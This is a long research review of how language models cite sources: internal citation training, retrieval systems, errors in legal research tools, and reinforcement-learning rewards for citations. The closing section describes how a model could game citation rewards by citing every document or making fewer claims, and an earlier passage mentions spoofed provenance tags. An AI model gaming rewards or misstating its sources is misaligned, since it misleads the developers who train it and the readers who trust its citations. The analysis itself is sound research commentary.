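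These are small models by current standards, and precision on RepliQA was still rising when the synthetic data reached 16 times the size of the original documents. Nobody knows how well the method would work on a frontier model. Size alone is evidently not enough. GPT-4.1 gave much better answers than any of the small models, but its citation precision was 23% on Wikipedia questions and zero on web pages and arXiv papers. (It had no list of titles to choose from, and it could hardly have known titles that a language model had made up for the experiment.)

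In a further experiment on RepliQA, Huang and colleagues gave models less and less of a document and recorded how often the models ranked its title first.

| What the model was given | Passive indexing | Passive indexing, more repetition | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
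| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Repeating the documents helped the passive model memorise titles, but made it slightly worse at citing them for an answer. TinyLlama failed in much the same way when the identifier came at the end. Active Indexing narrows the gap between memorising a title and citing it, but the drop from 95.2% to 54.2% is still large.

A model could guess some of the correct citations from the wording of the titles. To test this, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 RepliQA titles by how similar they were in meaning to each question and its answer. The true title ranked 208th on average. Citation precision was 55.9% where the true title was easiest to guess and 40.0% where it was hardest, a group in which the true title ranked 761st on average. Guessing helps, but it can't account for most of the correct citations.

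The model in this test was trained only on RepliQA and had an overall precision of 46.7%, compared with 24.4% for the model trained on the full corpus. The two models may also have had different amounts of synthetic data per document, so the comparison is rough. But if the extra documents caused the drop, the method may struggle with a real pre-training corpus, which can contain hundreds of millions of documents.

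Learning titles did little additional harm to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 56.0% to 50.5% after Active Indexing on RepliQA. It fell almost as far, to 50.8%, after training on the same documents without titles, so most of the drop came from continued training on a narrow set of documents.

### Real titles on the wrong claims

Restricted decoding guarantees that a cited document exists, but the model still has to pick a title from the list when none fits. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model was asked why online communities crumble as they become popular. It gave a sensible answer but repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada. In another, it was asked how Boston was addressing the digital divide and cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds relevant but does not contain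 the answer.

For a reader, such errors can be worse than invented titles, which are easier to catch.

Restricted decoding guarantees only that a cited title is in the corpus. Huang and colleagues found no evidence for some of their training answers, so their corpus includes 7,593 documents that GPT-4o wrote in the style of web pages to support those answers. A public system would need to link each title to a source that readers can open and have reason to trust.

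Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, found a similar pattern in a small test on Ontario tenancy law. They asked Qwen2.5-7B which provision governs a question, and gave full credit for the right section and subsection and half credit for the right section alone. Without fine-tuning, the model scored zero, and 81% of the provisions it cited did not exist. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and citations cut the share of invented provisions to 14.8%, but the score rose only to 0.148 because the model usually cited a real provision that was wrong for the question.

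Retrieval without fine-tuning scored 0.44, and retrieval with fine-tuning scored 0.481. Neither cited invented provisions, because both could cite only from the retrieved text. With only 27 questions and one run of each system, the difference between 0.44 and 0.481 is about one question and means nothing, but the gap between 0.148 and 0.44 is harder to dismiss.

### Combining memory with retrieval

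Huang and colleagues tested two ways of combining internal citations with retrieval, and don't suggest that internal citations should replace it. In the joint system, they fine-tuned the model to use both retrieved documents and the information in its weights. The fallback system uses ordinary retrieval, but switches to the joint system if the model classifies the retrieved documents as insufficient.

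They varied retrieval quality by mixing results from a keyword search, which did badly on these questions, with results from a better search based on meaning. The table shows the percentage of RepliQA questions answered correctly. In the "poor" column, 80% of the documents came from the keyword search.

| System | Poor retrieval | Good retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Retrieval only | 19.8 | 62.2 |
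| Joint | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Fallback | 32.9 | 62.5 |
| Better of the first two, chosen with hindsight | 41.8 | 70.5 |

When retrieval was poor, the model did better from memory than from the documents. With good retrieval, the fallback system beat retrieval alone by only 0.3 points, or about three questions in a thousand, and the joint system did worse than retrieval alone. Advocates of internal citation are right that retrieval sometimes fails, but a developer with a bad search engine would probably gain more from improving it than from adding internal citation.

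RepliQA is a hard test of memory, though. Its documents are fictional, so the model could learn about their subjects only from this training, and it would remember more about familiar subjects. The last row also shows that neither system made full use of what the model remembered. With good retrieval, the model could answer 8.3% of the questions from its weights when the retrieval system got them wrong. The fallback system answered only 6% of these correctly, presumably because it seldom detected that the retrieved documents were inadequate.

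### Does the identifier show where a fact came from?

The most ambitious claim for internal citations is that they reveal where the model learned a fact. Khalifa and colleagues consider them more faithful than external citations because the model itself produces them. Huang and colleagues argue that because Active Indexing presents each fact together with its document's title, a correct title is evidence both that the document supports the fact and that the model learned the fact from it.

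There is good reason to doubt this. As the training objective above shows, the model predicts the identifier from the question and the answer, just as it predicts any other text. It has no record of which documents changed its weights, and the identifiers it learns to predict are accurate only if the training labels are. If the developers had shuffled the titles before training, the model would presumably have learned to cite the wrong documents just as readily.

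In the experiment with invented people, each fact was in only one document, so a model that linked a fact to the right identifier had also named the document it learned the fact from. A fact on the web rarely has a single source, and the model may learn to link it to the title of a page that it didn't learn the fact from. Active Indexing complicates this further, because it also trains the model on synthetic questions and answers that contain the facts.

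In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model correctly gave the date of the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season, which was in a fictional document about intramural sports. But it cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which does not mention the game, so it must have got the date from somewhere else.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gives more systematic evidence that support and influence differ. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and tested it on 5,415 facts. To measure a passage's influence on an answer, they gave the finished model one more training step on the passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. It rose by an average of 0.52% for sentences that state the fact and 0.90% for sentences chosen by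 TrackStar, a method that estimates influence from the model's gradients.

Many of the influential passages didn't contain the fact, but mentioned one of the names or made a common answer more likely in general. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist. The model's answer, Addis Ababa, was correct, but it may well have been a guess from an Ethiopian name. A citation to a page about Shumye's death would support that answer without reflecting how the model arrived at it.

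The mismatch shrank as models grew and trained for longer, so it may be smaller in current systems. The test can also miss the sentence that taught a model a fact, because one more training step on that sentence will change very little if the model already knows the fact well.

Estimates of influence can also be inaccurate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents the models had learned each fact from. TRAK, a standard estimator, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact came from one document, but under 10% when each came from fifty. Better formulas recovered much of the loss, which suggests that some of the apparent gap between support and influence is measurement error. This objection applies less to Chang and colleagues' extra training step, which measures a passage's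 effect directly, however TrackStar chose it.

Their results also call into question the need for internal citations. When given a fact, an ordinary keyword search of all 365 million web passages put a supporting passage in its top ten results 84.5% of the time. A developer who has the training corpus and only wants a training document that supports the answer can search for one without retraining the model, so internal citation is worth the extra training mainly if it reveals something that a search can't. *DataDignity* (2026) tests such searches with decoy documents that stay on topic but lack the crucial fact.

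More recently, *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer instead of the document. When developers put a special token before the prompt, the model adds a tag to its response that identifies the dataset. With five datasets, the tags were right about 96% of the time for both models tested.

But a separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, which saw only the finished output, was right 98% to 99% of the time. The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and invented authors, so the classifier could identify them without knowing how the model had learned. Mo and colleagues therefore turned some of the questions into multiple choice, with a single letter as the answer. The accuracy of the outside methods collapsed, while the model's tags remained accurate. They take this as proof that the model has internalised where its knowledge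 came from. The result does show that the tags don't depend on the style of the answer, but the model could still read the question, which may be enough to identify the dataset.

The method also worked with 199 tags, one for each invented author. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone deliberately trains a model to give false tags, which makes made-up information seem more credible.

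### Quoting without identifiers

Another approach does without identifiers and trains the model to repeat its sources word for word. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, call theirs Quote-Tuning. It measures quotation by the share of an answer's 25-character strings that also occur in a trusted collection $C$, in this case Wikipedia:

$$\text{QUIP}_C(x) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character strings in } x \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{number of 25-character strings in } x}.$$

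The model writes several answers to each question. Software scores them and picks two of similar length, one of which quotes clearly more than the other. Direct preference optimisation, a training method, then makes the model more likely to write answers like the one that quotes more. No human has to label anything, and the model doesn't need retrieval when it answers.

For Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those in training, and from 26.8% to 41.4% on a different set. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also improved, and automatic measures of answer quality stayed about the same or rose slightly. When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original Llama 2 named LeBron James but credited Bill Russell with more in the same sentence. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in words that came largely from Wikipedia.

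Quote-Tuning doesn't produce citations. Its quotation checker detects whether a string occurs in Wikipedia but not which article it comes from, so the reader has to search for the source. A 25-character match is only about five words, which is too short to guarantee that a sentence is true. The Wikipedia passage on the MVP award contains the words "won the award a record six times", which would be scored the same in a false sentence about LeBron James.

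## The case for looking sources up before answering

Quote-Tuning leaves readers to find the source of a quotation. The main argument for retrieval is that the system already has the source, because it fetched the document before the model wrote anything. The document therefore exists, and the software can record where it came from so that readers can open it too. A model working only from its weights can't cite a paper published after its training, but a retrieval system can if its collection is up to date.

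Even with the right document, the system has to pick out the right passage, and the model has to read it correctly and cite it for the right claim.

### One question through a retrieval system

Suppose someone asks an assistant why Marrow Bay closed its beach in 2019, and the assistant can search council notices and newspaper articles.

Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of every document, splits it into passages, often of a few hundred words, and stores each passage with the document's title, date and address. But the collection may lack the document that answers the question, and a split can separate a statement from its qualification. Suppose a newspaper wrote, "Engineers have found a crack in the Harbour Street sewer. They do not yet know whether the bacteria came from it." If one passage ends after the first sentence, the model may never receive the second.

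When the question arrives, the software ranks the passages. A common method turns the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. For a question vector $q$ and a passage vector $p$, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}.$$

Many systems then pass the best few dozen passages to a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together. The main risk is that a passage with similar wording may be irrelevant. A notice about the same beach closing in 2016 would score nearly as high as the right one. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked the legal research assistant Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, and it relied on a source about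 "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

Next, the software numbers the top passages, copies them into the model's input and keeps a table matching each number to its address. Choosing how many passages to include is harder than numbering them, because the evidence may be missing if there are too few, and irrelevant passages can make the answer worse if there are too many.

The model then writes its answer with a citation number after each claim. It may misread a passage, attach the wrong number or add a fact from its weights. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another legal tool, wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Models also leave citations out, as Buchmann and Gurevych's tests showed.

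Finally, a program replaces each number with a link to the address in the table. The link can still be broken or lead to different content if the page has disappeared or changed since the software indexed it.

### Copied and typed addresses

In this example, the model writes "2" instead of an address, and a program copies the second address from the search log. If the model writes "7" when there are only five passages, the program can delete the citation. The cited page may not support the claim, but it can't be a page that the system never found. Restricted decoding gave a similar guarantee for titles.

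In other systems, the model generates the address itself, one token at a time, like any other text. Even with the right address in its input, it can drop a character, combine parts of two addresses or produce a plausible one from its weights. Retrieval makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, which is one reason an assistant with web search can still return a dead or invented link.

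Scholarly references have the same problem. *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) describes OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that answers research questions. OpenScholar sometimes cites papers from memory instead of retrieving them, and some of these may not exist. Its public demo shows such citations without a link, which is a useful warning, but readers can't see the difference once the answer is pasted into a document as plain text.

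Wallat and colleagues give three conditions for a faithful citation. A program can easily check the first, that the cited document is among those retrieved, but the other two are much harder to check.

### Citing during, before or after writing

The system just described cites while it writes. This is the simplest and fastest method because the model produces the answer and the citations in one pass, but the model has to choose each citation before writing the rest of the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych found that when models gave several citations, the later ones were less likely to be correct, except with the GPT models.

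A system can also select its evidence first and then write only from what it selected. An early example was WebGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3 in 2021. It searched the web through Microsoft Bing, saved extracts as it read, and composed an answer from them. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, OpenAI required the model to collect these references so that human evaluators could check the facts. Selecting evidence first ties the text closely to its sources, but it usually takes several calls to the model. Anything the selection misses will either be missing from the answer or come from the model's memory.

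The third option is to write the answer first and search for evidence afterwards. This works with any model, including one with no built-in citations. The search can also be more precise, because the software can look for the specific claim as well as the question. Some systems then edit claims that the evidence doesn't support. But the citations are post-rationalizations, because the sources can't have influenced the first draft. A search for a particular claim may also favour pages that agree with it over pages that would correct it.

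Adding citations after writing an answer can leave false claims without citations. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool make a claim based on an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the claim first, then added citations in a second pass and left out any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be false were the hardest to check, because they had no citation.

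In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterwards. They tested both approaches on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for nearly all the methods. On the questions from ALCE, the best-developed method for citing afterwards included 75% of the known correct sources, against 37% for its counterpart that cited during writing. On FEVER, a collection of short factual claims, citing during writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but included far fewer of the correct sources (27% against 74%). Human evaluators found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

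This recommendation should be treated with caution, because the methods differed in more than timing. Some also searched or checked their evidence repeatedly. The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile. The 94% accuracy score is an F1 score, so recall must be at least 88%, yet the paper defines coverage in almost the same way as recall and reports it as 27%. The study also did not test whether the model had used the sources it cited, and the main objection to citing afterwards is that it may not have.

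Retrieval had a clearer and larger effect than the timing of citations. When Saxena and colleagues added retrieval to a model that cited while writing, its accuracy on FEVER rose from 27% to 77%. On questions about long documents, it cited 58% of the correct sources, up from 11%.

### Citations to exact passages

A link to a 40-page document is of limited use to someone who wants to check one sentence. DeepMind's GopherCite, presented in 2022, addressed this by supporting its answers with word-for-word quotations. DeepMind trained it with reinforcement learning on human judgements and taught it to decline questions when unsure. According to the survey, human evaluators rated at most 80% of its responses as high quality.

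Developers can now get exact quotations as a standard service. With Anthropic's Citations API, released in 2025, a developer sends documents along with a question and turns citations on. The service splits ordinary text and PDF files into sentences, though developers can also supply their own passages. The answer comes back in pieces, and each cited piece has a record attached that contains

- the number of the document,
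- the words cited, and
- their position, which for plain text means the first and last character and for a PDF means the pages.

Suppose a council notice begins "The council closed Marrow Bay beach on 14 June 2019." That sentence is 52 characters long, so the record would give its position as 0 to 52. An application can use these numbers to highlight the sentence in the notice. The service copies the words from the document instead of having the model retype them, so the model can't misquote them.

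This guarantees that the cited words appear at the cited place in a document the developer supplied. It doesn't guarantee that the document is genuine or up to date, that the words support the claim, or that the model relied on them. For example, the service could accurately quote the sentence "Engineers have found a crack in the Harbour Street sewer" and attach it to the claim that the bacteria came from the sewer, which the sentence doesn't support.

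A highlighted sentence can even make an error harder to notice. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about camping on public land, it described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state-owned land an offence, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The court's opinion does describe this law, so an exact quotation would have looked convincing. But the court struck the law down in the same opinion, which a reader who looked only at the highlighted words would miss.

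Citing exact passages makes checking much faster. A reader can see at once whether the cited sentence contains the right date, and can read the surrounding text if the claim is important.

### The results for scientific literature

OpenScholar provides some of the best evidence for retrieval. Its creators published it in *Nature* in February 2026 and have released the model, search index and data. It searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 250 million passages. A retriever and reranker trained on scientific text select the passages, and a language model with 8 billion parameters writes a draft with citations. The model then criticises the draft, searches for more papers to fill the gaps, and revises the text and corrects its citations.

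According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), GPT-4o without retrieval made up 78% to 90% of its research citations, while OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts. Asai (2024) reports that when the developers connected GPT-4o to OpenScholar's search and revision system, its citation F1 on computer science questions rose from 0.1 to 39.5 out of 100, and its correctness score rose by 12%.

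Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with answers written by experts. The table shows how often they preferred the system's answer.

| System | Preferred to the expert's answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |
| OpenScholar with its own 8-billion-parameter model | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |

The rise from 32% to 70% is the most informative result because both figures come from the same language model. However, the scientists judged whole answers, so some of the improvement may have come from better coverage or organisation. And 39.5 is far better than 0.1, but it still means that many claims lack proper support.

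GPT-4o alone is also a weak baseline by now. The experiment shows how much retrieval helps a model that has none, but many current assistants can already search the web. Web search may not be enough, though. OpenScholar's lead developer, Akari Asai, told the university that the team first tried giving a model Google's search results. The model sometimes cited papers that were not the most relevant, relied on a single paper or took material from a random blog post. This observation was informal, but it suggests that OpenScholar succeeds partly because of a good collection and good ranking.

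OpenScholar's collection includes only open-access papers, so it does worse in fields where publishers keep most research behind paywalls. It sometimes cites a paper that mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it. Such a citation may support the claim, but it doesn't credit the right researchers, which was one of Silvello's concerns. OpenScholar also doesn't always cite the latest papers. When asked about large models in robotics, it cited a paper on a model with 307 million parameters, although one with 55 billion already existed. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes newer systems that build on this work, including DR Tulu, which searches in several steps.

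### What went wrong in search engines and legal tools

Commercial products gave less favourable results from the start. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023 with 1,450 queries each. Human graders found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

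Support was lowest for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, at 44.3%, probably because few web pages answered them directly. The search engines generally wrote an answer anyway. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%) but the lowest ratings for usefulness. It tended to stay close to the wording of its sources, even when they didn't fit the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. These products have since changed greatly or closed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

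The study by Magesh and colleagues is a harder test of the case for retrieval because of what the makers of the legal tools had promised. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The researchers put 202 legal questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024 and checked the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI gave what they call a hallucinated answer to 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, did so for slightly more than one in six.

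Later papers sometimes quote these figures as rates of fabrication, but they measure something much broader. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it

- contained any false statement, or
- was correct but cited a source for a key point that did not support it or did not apply.

The researchers classed refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations for key points as incomplete. In their example, someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. The same answer without a citation is incomplete. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, it is hallucinated, even though the answer is true and the case is real, because *Miranda* is about police questioning.

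The 17% to 33% is therefore the share of answers with at least one such error, not the share of citations that were wrong or of cited cases that did not exist. Longer answers are also more likely to be counted as containing an error, because they contain more statements that could be false. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

The tools sometimes invented material, as when Westlaw's assistant described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. But many of the errors involved real sources. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge. LexisNexis's promise about citations was accurate only in the sense that the link led to a real document.

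Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the lists of documents each tool had retrieved, and could often tell where the process had probably failed. The table shows how many of each tool's hallucinated answers involved each cause, and some answers had several.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
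| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted a false assumption in the question | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but misread them. In one answer, it cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided.

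Retrieval still seems to have helped. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in an online law and technology journal, reports a 43% hallucination rate for GPT-4 without retrieval in the same study. But some of the legal tools' advantage came from answering less often. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and accurate ones to only 19%. When Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool answered directly, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

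The study can't show how often lawyers meet such errors in everyday work, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately included difficult questions, such as ones on which courts disagree or the law had recently changed. The study is also old, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the tests appear to have used earlier versions of the products. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so misreadings like that of *Robers* should have become rarer. Better reading alone is less likely to fix the use of sources that no longer apply. An overruled case reads just like a valid one, and the system also has to find the separate decision that overruled it.

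## The case for rewarding citations that support their claims

A better search engine can't help when a model finds the right document but cites it for a claim the document doesn't support, as Westlaw's assistant did with *Robers*. Advocates of citation rewards think such errors persist because ordinary training never scores the citation. A model can learn to predict text and answer questions correctly without learning to attach the right source to each claim. They propose scoring citations during training, so that the model becomes more likely to produce ones that support its claims.

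Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, tested five open deep research agents that their developers had trained mainly on short questions with checkable answers. None of them gave citations when asked for long reports. GPT-5 did give citations when connected to the researchers' search tools, but on questions about scientific literature its citation precision was only 42.5% and its recall 33.7%. After training, the researchers' 8-billion-parameter model, DR Tulu, reached 90.5% precision and 71.6% recall on the same questions.

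Training can evidently make a large difference to citations, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training did so, because DR Tulu learned first from examples and then from several rewards at once.

### Learning from examples

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on well-cited answers. FRONT (2024) uses examples in which the model first copies supporting quotations from the retrieved documents and then writes an answer based on them.

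A search agent needs longer training examples that include the searches as well as the answer. Shao and colleagues collected about 16,000, most of them records of GPT-5 reasoning, calling search tools and writing a final answer with citations. They discarded records in the wrong format and, for short questions, records with a wrong answer, but did not check at this stage whether the citations supported the claims. Fine-tuning the base model, Qwen3-8B, on these records still raised its citation precision from 53.7% to 65.3% and its citation recall from 40.3% to 51.6%.

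In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from the same base model and used only 200 examples, written by GPT-5.1. Precision rose to 83.9% and recall to 61.4%. The two sets differ in questions and teacher as well as size, so the comparison is loose, but a large number of examples is clearly not essential. Shao and colleagues noticed that their full set gave slightly worse citation scores than a part of it, but they used the full set because it helped with short questions.

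Fine-tuning of this kind puts too little weight on citing the right source, because the model learns to predict every token of the example and the source's identifier is only a few tokens among thousands. Training penalizes a wrong identifier about as much as a wrong adjective. The student also learns from the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher attached a source that doesn't support the claim, the student learns to do the same.

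Reinforcement learning can directly score the citations in a model's own answers. In an early attempt, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) rewarded citations for being supportive and relevant, and also rewarded correct answers so that accuracy would not suffer. On the ALCE questions, their version of LLaMA-2-7B did better than GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are long out of date, but more recent systems still combine separate scores for citations and content.

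### How a citation reward is calculated

Most of these systems use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, eight in the case of DR Tulu, and each gets a reward. If answer $i$ has reward $R_i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

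Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Only differences in reward within the group affect training, so the model learns nothing from a reward that every answer earns.

DR Tulu's search tools give each extract they return, called a snippet, its own identifier. When the model writes its answer, it wraps each claim in a tag that contains the identifiers of the snippets it is citing. To compute the reward, software divides the answer into claims and looks up the snippets, and GPT-4.1-mini acts as the judge. Each claim gets two scores:

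- **Recall.** If the claim has citations, the judge reads the cited snippets together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. The score is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
- **Precision.** The score is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim without citations gets 1.

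The software combines the two into an F1 score for each claim and takes the average, $\overline{F_1}$. It also computes $R_{\text{fmt}}$, the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the tools really returned. This is 0 if the answer has no citations. The citation reward is

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

Suppose an answer has an average F1 of 0.5, and nine of its ten identifiers are valid. Its reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. An answer whose identifiers are all valid but whose snippets support none of its claims gets 0.4.

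The 0.4 reward for an answer with useless citations matters less than its size suggests. Once the model has learned to copy identifiers correctly, every answer in the group receives this reward, so only differences in how well the citations support their claims affect training.

The Marrow Bay answer shows how the scoring works in detail. Suppose that a model has cited four snippets, all with valid identifiers.

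| Claim | Snippets cited | Judge's verdict | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrow Bay closed its beach in June 2019. | 1 | Full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Water samples contained twelve times the permitted level of *E. coli*. | 2, 4 | Full support from 2; 4 is about parking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bacteria came from a cracked sewer. | 3 | Partial support: engineers suspect the sewer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
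| Swimming in such water can cause stomach illness. | none | Needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.67, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.80. The sewer claim earns two thirds of the credit here but would earn nothing under ALCE. ALCE would also mark down the second claim for its useless citation to the parking page. DR Tulu's precision score doesn't penalize that citation, because the judge assesses all the snippets for a claim together.

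Zhu and colleagues kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but made the second part harder to earn:

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = v \cdot m \cdot (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n).$$

Here $v$ is the share of valid identifiers, and $m$ is the share of cited passages that are more than a few words long. The value of $d$ depends on how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and $n$ rises with the number of different valid sources, up to six. All four lie between 0 and 1, so the two answers above would get at most 0.66 and 0.4 under this formula.

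In DeepRubric, citations account for only a fifth of the total reward. Half comes from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, such as a fact the report should contain or a comparison it should make. The rest depends on the output's format and the number of searches. DR Tulu also relies mainly on rubrics, which another model keeps revising during training.

### How much the reward contributes

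Both models cited much better after reinforcement learning. The figures below are for the same set of questions about scientific literature.

| Model | Training | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | None of the training described here | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu | Examples | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
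| DeepRubric | Examples | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |

These scores came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which neither group used as its judge during training, so the models didn't just learn the quirks of one judge.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues split one training run at step 650, continued one copy with the reward and the other without it, and compared them at step 1,300. Continuing the reward had no measurable benefit. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the scientific questions, where citation precision and recall make up half of the score, the figures were 86.4 and 86.7.

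This doesn't show that the reward is useless, because both copies had already trained with it for 650 steps. Shao and colleagues say the reward had levelled off by then. They also switched it off at this point in their main run, since the many calls to the judge greatly slowed training, but had to switch it on again at step 3,350 because the citations had got worse.

Zhu and colleagues tested two intermediate versions of DR Tulu. At step 1,000, citation precision was 90.6% and recall was 76.1%. By step 1,900, with the reward still off, they had fallen to 88.6% and 73.7%. The final version, after 4,000 steps, had a precision of 90.5%, but its recall had fallen to 71.6% even though the reward was on for the last 650 steps.

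DR Tulu seems to have learned to cite early in reinforcement learning and then slowly lost some of the habit. A full run without the citation reward would show whether the rubrics alone could have taught it to cite. Shao and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to test every combination of their secondary rewards. DeepRubric doesn't test this either, since all its variants include the citation reward. Although the evidence that reinforcement learning improves citations is strong, the evidence for this particular reward is mostly indirect.

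The reward doesn't seem to need a powerful judge. Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models, both for judging and for writing the rubrics, with Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the score on the scientific questions was 85.3 instead of 85.8.

### Citing everything and claiming little

Reinforcement learning makes whatever raises the score more common, including tricks the designers didn't intend. One trick is to cite every document for every claim, which would probably earn full marks under DR Tulu's formula. The judge reads all the cited snippets together, so if any of them supports the claim, the claim scores 1 for both recall and precision. DeepRubric's formula adds a small bonus for citing more sources, up to six.

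Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a penalty for this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Wikipedia. Their questions require facts from several documents, and a judge compares the model's citations with a list of the facts needed. It gives one score for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary evidence the cited documents contain, and another for redundancy, meaning how many of the citations are irrelevant. After standardising each score within the group of answers, as in the formula for $A_i$, the software combines them:

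$$A = 2 \times \text{outcome} + 3 \times \text{coverage} - 1 \times \text{redundancy}.$$

The outcome score is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a variable amount for a refusal. Citing an irrelevant document now lowers the model's reward. But coverage has three times the weight of redundancy, so a model that isn't sure whether it needs a document will often score higher by citing it. Zhang and colleagues vary the reward for refusing but not these weights, so their experiments don't show how well the penalty works.

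As with ALCE's scores, a model can also earn a higher reward by making fewer claims. Deleting the last two sentences of the Marrow Bay answer would raise its reward from 0.80 to 1. DR Tulu's judge also gives full marks to an uncited sentence that needs no citation, so an answer with nine truisms and one well-supported fact would score 1. The citation reward is therefore not enough by itself. A rubric that gives credit for particular facts encourages the model to include them.

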